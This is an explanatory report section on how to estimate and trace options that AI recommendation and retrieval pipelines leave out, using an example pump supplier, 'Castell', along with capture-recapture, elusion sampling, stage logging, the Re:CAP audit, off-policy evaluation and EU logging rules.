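The largest application to language models so far comes from Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times for 20 mathematical theorems, at a temperature of 1 and with no top-p cutoff. They kept only names they could find on Wikipedia, MathSciNet or ProofWiki, and counted two names as the same theorem if they led to the same page. They then estimated how many more theorems would appear if they asked 100 times as many questions.

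The basic formula for such a forecast is

t·f₁ − t²·f₂ + t³·f₃ − …

where t is the number of additional draws divided by the number already made. With t at 100, the third term is multiplied by a million, so small accidents in the counts would swamp the result. Li and colleagues used a smoothed version that shrinks the later terms.

| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 |
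| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 |

GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher estimated total because more of its theorems were rare. To check the method, Li and colleagues hid part of the data and predicted how many new theorems it would contain. The predictions were close, but the hidden part was at most three times as large as the part they used, while the totals in the table are extrapolated 100 times as far.

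It is also hard to believe that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had learned 201 theorems when a Llama model with three billion parameters had learned 1,331. More likely, Claude's answers were more repetitive. Tests of the settings support this explanation. The number of theorems seen and the estimated total were both highest at the higher of two temperatures with top-p switched off, and clearer instructions and longer lists also raised them. None of these settings changes what a model has learned. The table is therefore better evidence of how many theorems this prompt would eventually draw out than of how many each model has learned. That is still useful to someone buying an AI adviser, who also has to get options out of it with a prompt.

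### Is the missing part worth finding?

Spangher and colleagues wanted to know how much better a prompt could become. They collected short fragments that improved a model's performance, used the Chao formula to estimate how many remained undiscovered, and tried to estimate how much those would improve performance. Their other experiments, on which concepts one language model can convey to another, use a different method.

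The count was very uncertain. The estimate for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, was 337, but leaving out one batch of suggestions at a time gave estimates from 159 to 498. A stricter check put the lower limit at 23.

On four of five tasks, fragments found once raised scores more than fragments found three or more times. On HotpotQA, the average gain was 0.027 for fragments found once and 0.004 for the more common ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score. This evidence comes from prompts rather than advice, but it is a reason not to assume that whatever a search has missed is minor.

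Estimating the value of the missing fragments proved harder than counting them. Spangher and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores so far and treated its ceiling as the best achievable result. Later scores exceeded that ceiling 27% of the time, against a target of at most 5%. A corrected version failed much less often over short distances, but on five of the six tasks its ceiling was the best score already seen, so it assigned no value to the undiscovered fragments.

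### Sampling the discard pile

A retriever or reranker leaves a list of everything it dropped, so a developer can check part of it. Lawyers do this when software has sorted millions of documents for a court case. In an elusion test, people check a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate the elusion rate, which is the share of discarded documents that are relevant.

Suppose a filter discards 50,000 items and a random sample of 300 of them contains nothing relevant. If a share x of the discarded items were relevant, the chance of finding none in the sample would be about (1 − x)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives an x of about 1%, so the sample rules out shares above about 1% at 95% confidence. Up to about 500 of the discarded items could still be relevant.

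Whether 500 is a lot depends on how many relevant items the filter kept. Recall is at least 95% if it kept 10,000, but could be as low as 50% if it kept only 500. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, gives an example with a million documents, of which 100,000 are relevant. The software discards 900,000 documents, and 5% of those, or 45,000, are relevant, so recall is only 55%.

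The test is weak when good options are rare. If ten suitable suppliers were among the 9,800 that the manufacturer's retriever dropped, a random sample of 300 would miss all ten about 73% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the developer would have to check more than 2,500 profiles.

One remedy is to sample more heavily where good options are more likely. The developer could check 100 of the 800 suppliers ranked 201st to 1,000th, and 200 of the 9,000 below them. Each suitable supplier found in the upper group then counts as eight, because the sample covers one in eight. Two finds there would suggest about 16 missed suppliers, and Castell, in 900th place, would have a one in eight chance of being checked. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023) calls this weighting the Horvitz–Thompson estimator and cites earlier work in which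 it was more accurate than uniform sampling. The drawback is less certainty about the lower group. If none of the 200 suppliers checked there is suitable, the group could still contain about 134 that are.

Document reviewers often used a sample of 2,399 documents, which gives a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls this "an odd fixation". The margin assumes the worst case, in which half the documents in the pile are relevant. If a sample of 2,399 contains no relevant documents, the upper bound on the share of relevant documents in the pile is about 0.12%, or about 62 in a pile of 50,000.

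A sampling test becomes unreliable if it is repeated until it passes. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes a common practice in which reviewers stop if a sample from the discard pile contains nothing relevant, and otherwise retrain the software and sample again. A pile that is 1% relevant passes a test of 300 documents 5% of the time. If retraining barely improves the pile, the chance that it passes at least once in ten attempts is about 40%.

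The people who check the sample also make mistakes. Grossman and Cormack expect a competent reviewer to recognise at most about 70% of relevant documents. At that rate, the 500 items in the first example become about 700. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* adds that sampling only the discard pile can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers accepted and rejected. The equivalent in the supplier pipeline is to check some of the 180 suppliers the reranker dropped and the 17 the language model read but did not name.

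When a language model writes advice from memory, nobody has a list of the answers it could have given, so nobody can take a random sample of the ones it left out. A developer can check the answers that a later filter rejected, but this check misses any answer the model never wrote.

### Comparing two lists

Two independent sources can reveal missing options even when nobody has a complete list. Suppose one source finds 40 valid options, another finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second source found half of the first source's 40. If it also found half of all the options that exist, its 30 must be half the total:

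40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together, the lists contain 50 distinct options, so about ten are on neither list. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture because they use it to estimate animal numbers by marking some animals, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives a version for small samples, the Chapman estimate, which replaces 40, 30 and 20 with 41, 31 and 21 and subtracts 1 at the end, giving 59.5 options in total.

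The calculation assumes that an option on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. In practice, both sources tend to find the well-known suppliers. Suppose there are 100 suitable suppliers, 50 well-known and 50 obscure, and each source finds 80% of the well-known ones and 20% of the obscure ones. Each list then has 50 names, and about 34 are on both. The formula gives a total of about 74, which implies that seven or eight suppliers are missing from both lists, when the real number is 34.

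The estimate leaves out options that neither source can find. The lists of 40 and 30 would look the same if another 40 suppliers had profiles that both retrievers always missed. Two runs of the same model, or two models trained on similar text, are therefore poor choices. A language model and a trade association's directory would be better, since they are more likely to miss different firms. But if the sources specialise in different things, with one mostly finding foundries and the other mostly finding machine shops, the lists will share few names and the estimate will be too high.

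Invalid options also raise the estimate. If one list contains all 60 valid options and the other contains 40 options, only 30 of them valid, the formula gives 60 × 40 / 30 = 80, even though the first list is missing nothing.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture to estimate how many defects remain after several people inspect a document. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* describes experiments in which Briand and colleagues put between 15 and 29 known defects back into each document before the inspections, so they could compare the estimates with the true number. A developer could test an estimate the same way, using a small directory in which somebody has already checked every supplier.

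### What counts as the same option

All of these numbers depend on when two answers count as one. The table applies three invented grouping rules to the same 200 draws.

| Answers count as the same if they have | Distinct options | Seen once | Seen twice | Missing mass | Chao total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| identical wording | 20 | 12 | 2 | 6% | 56 |
| the same firm | 12 | 4 | 2 | 2% | 16 |
| the same parent company | 8 | 1 | 2 | 0.5% | 8 |

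Spangher and colleagues found the same effect in real data. They collected 180 prompt fragments for each task and grouped them by the share of words they had in common. When fragments had to share at least half their words to count as the same, nearly every one was distinct, and the estimated chance that the next would be new stayed near 100%. When sharing a quarter of their words was enough, the estimated totals became finite, ranging from about 191 for one task to about 550 for another.

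Li and colleagues grouped answers to open-ended questions by similarity of meaning, using several similarity thresholds. For six of the models, the share of the estimated total that had already appeared stayed between 20% and 25% across these thresholds. The number of distinct answers observed and the estimated total can still change with the threshold, even when the share stays in this range.

Grouping matters just as much with two lists. If five of the 20 shared suppliers appear under different names, a program that compares names will find only 15 matches. The estimated total then rises from 60 to 80, and the estimated number missing from both lists from ten to 25. In an elusion test, a discarded profile might belong to a firm that is already on the shortlist under another name. It would count as a miss only if the test counts profiles rather than firms.

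For advice, two answers are the same option if the buyer would do the same thing after reading either. "Gale" and "Gale Ltd" lead to the same order, while "repair the pump" and "replace the pump" lead to different actions. In doubtful cases, such as two branches of one firm with different delivery times, the developer can calculate the estimate both ways and report the range.

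## How can an auditor find where a particular option was lost?

An auditor with access to every stage can find out which step removed Castell, provided the system saved the right records. An estimate that four suppliers are missing doesn't identify the step.

### Following Castell through the pipeline

Database researchers call this a "why-not" question. *Why so? or Why no?* (2009) retells an example by Chapman and Jagadish in which a shopper asks a bookshop's database for the books in the shop's window, gets one by Euripides and wonders why one by Hrotsvit is missing. A common method traces the missing item forward through the query to find the step that removed it, called the "picky" step.

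*To not miss the forest for the trees* (2021) distinguishes explanations for a missing item that point to missing data, to a step in the query, or to a change that would bring the item back. In the supplier example, missing data explains Dorn's absence and the retriever's cutoff explains Castell's. A cutoff of 900 would have let Castell through.

To trace a supplier this way, the auditor needs a record from each stage:

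| Stage | What to save | Castell's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Directory | Version, date and supplier IDs | Present |
| Request | The buyer's words and any search text the adviser wrote | "machined valve bodies" |
| Retriever | IDs, scores, ranks, cutoff, settings and reasons for removal | Ranked 900th, cutoff at 200 |
| Reranker | The same | Never received |
| Prompt | The exact text given to the language model, in order | Absent |
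| Language model | Model version, sampling settings and full answer | Not named |

An auditor needs to know why an option was removed. A program might drop a supplier because it scored low, looked like a duplicate, or failed a location rule, or because a search timed out. Sometimes the retriever finds a document, but the text the model receives leaves out the useful part. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls this a packing failure. If the system logged only the retrieved documents, the auditor would wrongly blame the language model.

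The request needs its own entry because the adviser can change it. Hallak and colleagues list 19 ways product advice can fail. In one example, a model correctly identifies the requirement that a car seat six people, then lowers it to five before searching for candidates.

Saving all this can take little storage. At eight bytes per supplier for an ID and a score, a record of all 10,000 suppliers takes 80 kilobytes per request. Larger systems usually save less. *From Waste to Discovery* (Fan, Meng et al., 2026) describes a system at the shopping platform Taobao that logs the 200 highest-scoring videos the user didn't see in each session. This increased total storage by 0.46%. When Taobao gave these videos another chance to appear, people watched 2.6% more videos to the end, so some of the discarded videos were worth keeping. But the log contains only videos that reached the ranker and scored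 well there. A similar log of suppliers would not include Castell, which the retriever dropped.

Stage records can also reveal patterns across many items. In *PinEqualizer*, Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the content entering each stage of Pinterest's recommenders was new, and how likely new content was to survive that stage. On the page that suggests related posts, new posts got through retrieval about as often as old ones, but most then fell below the ranking cutoff. In search, the losses began at retrieval. To check whether suitable new posts existed, the team retrieved far more new posts than usual for a sample of queries and ran the relevance model on them. The model rated some as relevant, which showed that the retriever had been missing suitable posts.

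### Handing the missing supplier to the next stage

Finding the first cut doesn't show whether Castell would have survived the later ones. The auditor can test this by putting Castell back and running the rest of the pipeline. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) uses records complete enough to resume a run from any step, which makes such tests possible. For Castell, the test could go like this:

1. Put Castell in place of the last of the 200 suppliers the reranker received, and record its new rank.
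2. Whatever that rank is, put Castell's profile in place of the last of the 20 that the language model received.
3. Run the language model 20 times, shuffling the profiles each time.
4. Repeat the test with an unsuitable firm in Castell's place.

Step 2 is a supplied-list test, which shows whether the final judge would choose the option if it were on the list. Suppose the reranker puts Castell 35th, and the language model names Castell in 14 of 20 runs but the unsuitable firm in only one. Repairing only the retriever would not help, because the reranker would still drop Castell. If the language model never named Castell, the earlier cuts made no difference to this answer, though rejecting Castell might still be a mistake.

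*Locating Failure in Multi-Page Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to questions about long documents. It gives the model the correct pages directly and keeps the other stages fixed.

The shuffling is necessary because some models tend to pick the option in a particular position. When Hallak and colleagues showed Llama-8B two cars in both orders, in 26% of cases it picked the first-listed car both times.

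A simpler approach is to use rules to decide which component caused an error. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) attributes an error to the reranker if it removed any relevant passage, and to the generator if more than half of the relevant passages reached it. Both rules can apply to the same error. The first rule also counts removals that probably did no harm, such as the removal of one of three passages that all contain the answer. An auditor can find out whether a removal mattered by putting the passage back and checking whether the answer changes.

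### Planting suitable suppliers

An auditor often doesn't know which suitable suppliers the system missed, but past choices can provide test cases. *Decision4Rec* (2026) checked whether the item each user took next was among a trained recommender's top 30 candidates. It was for only 11.9% to 23.4% of users, depending on the type of product. An auditor could trace the missing item for each of the other users.

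An auditor can also run a seeded test by adding invented but suitable suppliers to a copy of the directory and recording how far each one gets. The profiles can come in pairs that differ in one respect, such as one offering "valve bodies" and the other "flow-control components". If 18 of 20 profiles with the first wording pass the retriever but only 7 of 20 with the second do, wording is causing losses.

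Planting one supplier at a time works best, because 40 suitable newcomers would compete with one another for 20 places. The directory must also contain enough competitors. Taghavi and colleagues counted a place in the top 50 as a hit and found that their retrievability scores became stable only with pools of about 400 or more candidates. With a pool of 100, a random ranking would put any given candidate in the top 50 half the time.

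Invented suppliers have no purchase history, so if a system learns from purchases, the test shows how the system treats newcomers, not established firms.

Auditors can test their own methods by planting faults, as *When Failures Propagate* does. For example, it removes the retrieved evidence, so the researchers know which stage is to blame. If a method blames the wrong stage for a planted fault, auditors shouldn't use it to decide what happened to Castell.

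### Re:CAP: searching for what the answer left out

Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Re:CAP*, describe an audit that JPMorgan researchers built for systems without a list of correct documents. After a RAG system has retrieved documents and answered a question, the audit works like this:

1. A language model lists the topics that the answer and the retrieved documents cover, along with the names, numbers and dates in the question and answer.
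2. It writes five questions about relevant topics missing from the list. Each question must include one of those names, numbers or dates.
3. The system's own retriever returns up to 50 documents for each question.
4. A language model labels each new document as a new topic, a subtopic, redundant, irrelevant or contradictory. New topics and subtopics count as gaps.
5. The audit repeats from step 2, usually for at most three rounds, and stops early if it finds nothing new or reaches 50 topics.

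Joshi and colleagues tested this on collections whose relevant documents were already known. MuSiQue and HotPotQA contain questions that require several facts, and TREC-COVID contains questions about biomedical papers. The table shows the share of relevant documents recovered by Re:CAP that other searches, using the original question, did not return in their first 500 results.

| Collection | Keyword search | Embedding search | Hybrid search | All three combined |
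|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 29.4% | 14.8% | 22.6% | 10.0% |
| HotPotQA | 9.2% | 13.7% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| TREC-COVID | 48.0% | 48.0% | 30.0% | 21.2% |

Re:CAP itself used hybrid search, so the hybrid column is a better measure of what the new questions added than the keyword figures (from 9% to 48%), which are the paper's headline result. The 21.2% is also impressive, since those documents were missing from three lists of 500.

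Re:CAP found different documents, but not always more. On TREC-COVID, it recovered 22.1% of the relevant documents after examining about 378 documents per question. Keyword search found 24.1% in its first 500 results and 32.6% in its first 1,000.

Three annotators then compared some of the documents with the original answers. Of 123 relevant documents that all three searches had missed, 78.9% added useful information. Of 180 documents that the audit had labelled as gaps on two live systems, 73.9% did, so about a quarter of those labels were false alarms. On one of those systems, the audit found at least one gap for 197 of 200 questions, so a gap by itself doesn't show that an answer is bad.

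In another test, the researchers removed relevant documents from the initial results for 91 questions, and the audit found 98% to 100% of them again. This was a fairly easy test, because the same retriever had originally ranked those documents in its top ten.

The audit makes 250 to 500 language-model calls per question, which cost $0.59 to $2.05 in the tests. Joshi and colleagues recommend running it on a sample of questions, for example before changing the retriever. Using a smaller model for everything except the original answer cut the cost by 78% on HotPotQA and lowered recall by half a percentage point.

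Re:CAP searches with the same retriever, so it can't find a document that the retriever never returns for any of the new questions, or one that isn't in the collection. It also relies on a language model to predict what might be missing. For one question about a film actor, the original answer named the wrong person, and the new questions were still about him, so the actress in the correct answer never came up. When Re:CAP did worse than ordinary search on questions with a few relevant documents, 95% of the documents it missed had never reached the judge.

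Re:CAP defines a topic as a kind of information, and this limitation matters more for the pump manufacturer. "Firms that machine valve bodies" could count as one topic, so an answer that named three such firms would cover it, and the audit might label Castell's profile redundant. Joshi and colleagues advise tracking topics in finer detail when users need every instance, which for suppliers would mean counting each firm separately.

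### Why ordinary logs can't answer the question

A company might hope to learn from its existing records whether it should have recommended Castell. Those records show what buyers did with the suppliers they saw. Off-policy evaluation uses such data to estimate how well a different system would have performed. A standard method, inverse-propensity weighting, calculates

V̂ = (1/n) × Σ [π(yᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(yᵢ | xᵢ)] × rᵢ

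For each of n past requests, xᵢ is the request, yᵢ is the option shown and rᵢ is the result, such as the money saved. The old system showed that option with probability π₀, and the new system would show it with probability π. If the new system would show an option twice as often as the old one, each past result for that option counts double.

Suppose the two systems recommend one supplier each time, with these probabilities:

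| Supplier | Old system | New system | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott | 80% | 50% | 10 |
| Brandt | 20% | 25% | 20 |
| Castell | 0% | 25% | 40 |

The new system's true value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 20 + 0.25 × 40 = 20. But the old records contain no results for Castell, so the estimate settles at 10 no matter how many records there are.

*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that the error always equals the expected reward from the options the old system never showed. Here, that is 0.25 × 40 = 10. The method is unbiased only if the old system had full support, meaning a positive chance of showing every option that the new system might show.

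The formula in effect gives the missing options a reward of zero. Castell therefore looks worthless when results are savings, but would look perfect if results were losses, recorded as negative numbers. In an example by Sachdeva and colleagues, rewards run from −1 to 0, and a bad system with a true value of −0.7 makes 60% of its choices among unseen options. Its estimated value can be as high as −0.1, the true value of a good system, so a developer could pick the bad one even with unlimited data.

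Sachdeva and colleagues examine three remedies. The developer can forbid the new system from choosing options the old one never showed, estimate those options' rewards from similar options, or allow only new systems that rarely choose them. The last remedy worked particularly well in their tests. All three can make learning safer, but none reveals Castell's true value, and forbidding unseen options would make the original omission permanent.

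In a two-stage system, an option needs a chance of passing both stages. *CASP* (Chapagain, 2026) multiplies the old system's probability of using a particular candidate generator by its probability of then choosing the item. If either is zero, the company can't use the records to evaluate that choice. A company therefore learns nothing about Castell by shuffling the final 20 suppliers at random, because Castell is never among them.

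### What a little random exposure buys

Suppose the old system had instead recommended Castell for 1% of requests, taking that share from Abbott. Castell would appear about 100 times in 10,000 requests, and counting each result 25 times (0.25 / 0.01) would make the estimate right on average.

It would also be noisy, because so much depends on so few results. Chapagain measures this with a support burden, the average squared weight, which here is

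0.5² / 0.79 + 0.25² / 0.20 + 0.25² / 0.01 ≈ 6.9

The 10,000 records are worth roughly 10,000 / 6.9, or 1,450, records from the new system itself. If Castell had appeared for only 0.1% of requests, the same records would be worth about 160. Chapagain's method subtracts a penalty for this burden from a system's estimated value, so it favours systems that the records can evaluate reliably.

*KuaiRand* (2022) describes random exposure on a large video platform. For a fixed share of recommendation lists, the researchers replaced one video with a random one from a pool of 7,583. They made about 1.2 million replacements, which gave each video in the pool about 156 random showings on average. The dataset's 322 million ordinary recommendations included 32 million different videos. Spread across all of those, the same number of replacements would have given only one showing for every 27 videos.

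*When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2026) compared records of ordinary recommendations and random replacements for the same 12,472 users. The random replacements covered 7,274 videos from the pool, while the ordinary recommendations covered 5,494. For videos in both sets, the average watch ratio (roughly the share of a video that people watched) was 0.34 for ordinary recommendations and 0.13 for random replacements.

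A video's average in the ordinary records partly reflects the audience that the system chose for it, and the gap suggests that random exposure removes much of that effect. It also suggests that users got videos that suited them less well. Platforms can limit this harm by experimenting on a small share of traffic. *Online Matching* (2023) used 1% to 2% of traffic to explore new videos and reports that the gains from showing the successful ones to everyone else far outweighed the losses.

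Random exposure shows how an option performs with the people who saw it. If only one request in 1,000 comes from a pump manufacturer, 100 random showings of Castell will probably not reach one. A better design for this purpose would fill one place with a random choice from the 800 suppliers ranked 201st to 1,000th for the same request. Castell would then have a 1 in 800 chance of appearing each time it fell in that range. The company would need to save that probability, because the formula divides by it.

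### What an outsider can learn

An auditor who can only send requests has to work from the answers. Repeating the request shows how often Castell appears, though 50 answers without it still allow a true rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence. Changing the request can then narrow down the cause:

- If Castell appears when the request uses the words of its own profile, the system can reach it, and the original wording probably caused the loss.
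- If Castell doesn't appear even when the auditor asks for it by name, it may be missing from the directory or the index.
- If the auditor pastes in Castell's profile and the model recommends it, the model can choose Castell once it has the information.

These tests can only suggest where the option was lost. Asking about Castell by name may prompt the model to favour it, and the company can change the system between requests.

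Some assistants show their searches and sources, so an auditor can examine retrieval separately from the final choice. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 37,000 runs, covering 215 shopping and business requests and 533 brands, and recorded whether each relevant brand was absent, appeared only in the search material, was mentioned in the answer or was recommended. The table shows results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort.

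| Type of brand | Appeared in the search material | Recommended once it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Category leaders | 77% | 40% |
| Established challengers | 60% | 47% |
| Mid-market brands | 23% | 35% |
| Specialists | 8% | 25% |
| Regional brands | 3% | 13% |

Regional brands appeared about one twenty-fifth as often as category leaders, but once they appeared, the model recommended them about a third as often as it recommended the leaders. Most of the difference therefore arose during the search. Of the specialist brands that appeared anywhere in the study, 60% appeared only when the researchers replaced the assistants' built-in search with other search tools.

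"Relevant" here means that a brand is in the same industry as the request. A British payroll company may be a poor choice for most payroll requests, so some of these absences were probably correct. Jack and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't show why a brand dropped out. They also work for a company that helps brands market themselves to AI systems, which gives them an interest in finding a problem.

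An auditor can learn more about the writing stage from token probabilities than from repeated answers. If a service returned the 20 most probable tokens after "I recommend", the auditor might learn from one answer that Gale had a 2% chance, provided the service reported the probabilities from before its cutoff. In 2025, OpenAI's interface could return up to 20 alternatives for each token with some models, but not with its reasoning models, and Anthropic's interface returned none.

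Even a list of 20 alternative tokens can miss an option whose first token ranks lower, and scoring a long name requires a probability for every token. An auditor also can't learn anything about Castell from the probabilities if its profile never reached the model. Outsiders can't always change the settings, either. Some Claude models reject custom sampling settings, and Joshi and colleagues found that the version of GPT-5.5 available to them ran only at its default temperature of 1.

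### What the law requires companies to keep

Neither of the EU's two main laws in this area expressly requires companies to keep a list of candidates they didn't show.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, so that companies can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Providers and users must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. The article doesn't specify most of what the logs must contain. Its most detailed list, for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, includes the inputs that led to a match but not those that didn't.

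The pump manufacturer's adviser would probably not count as high-risk, but a program that filters job applications generally would. The options such a program drops are applicants, and Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions the right to an explanation of the AI system's role. An employer would find it hard to explain a rejection without knowing which stage removed the applicant, so companies have a reason to keep records of each stage even though the article doesn't require them.

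Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. A supplier might learn from this that location and past sales affect its ranking, but not that it came 900th for a particular request.

Article 40 goes further for the largest platforms and search engines. Regulators can ask them to explain how their recommender systems work, and approved researchers can request data to study risks to society. But a platform can ask for changes to a request if it doesn't have access to the data, so researchers may get nothing about unshown candidates if the platform never saved them.
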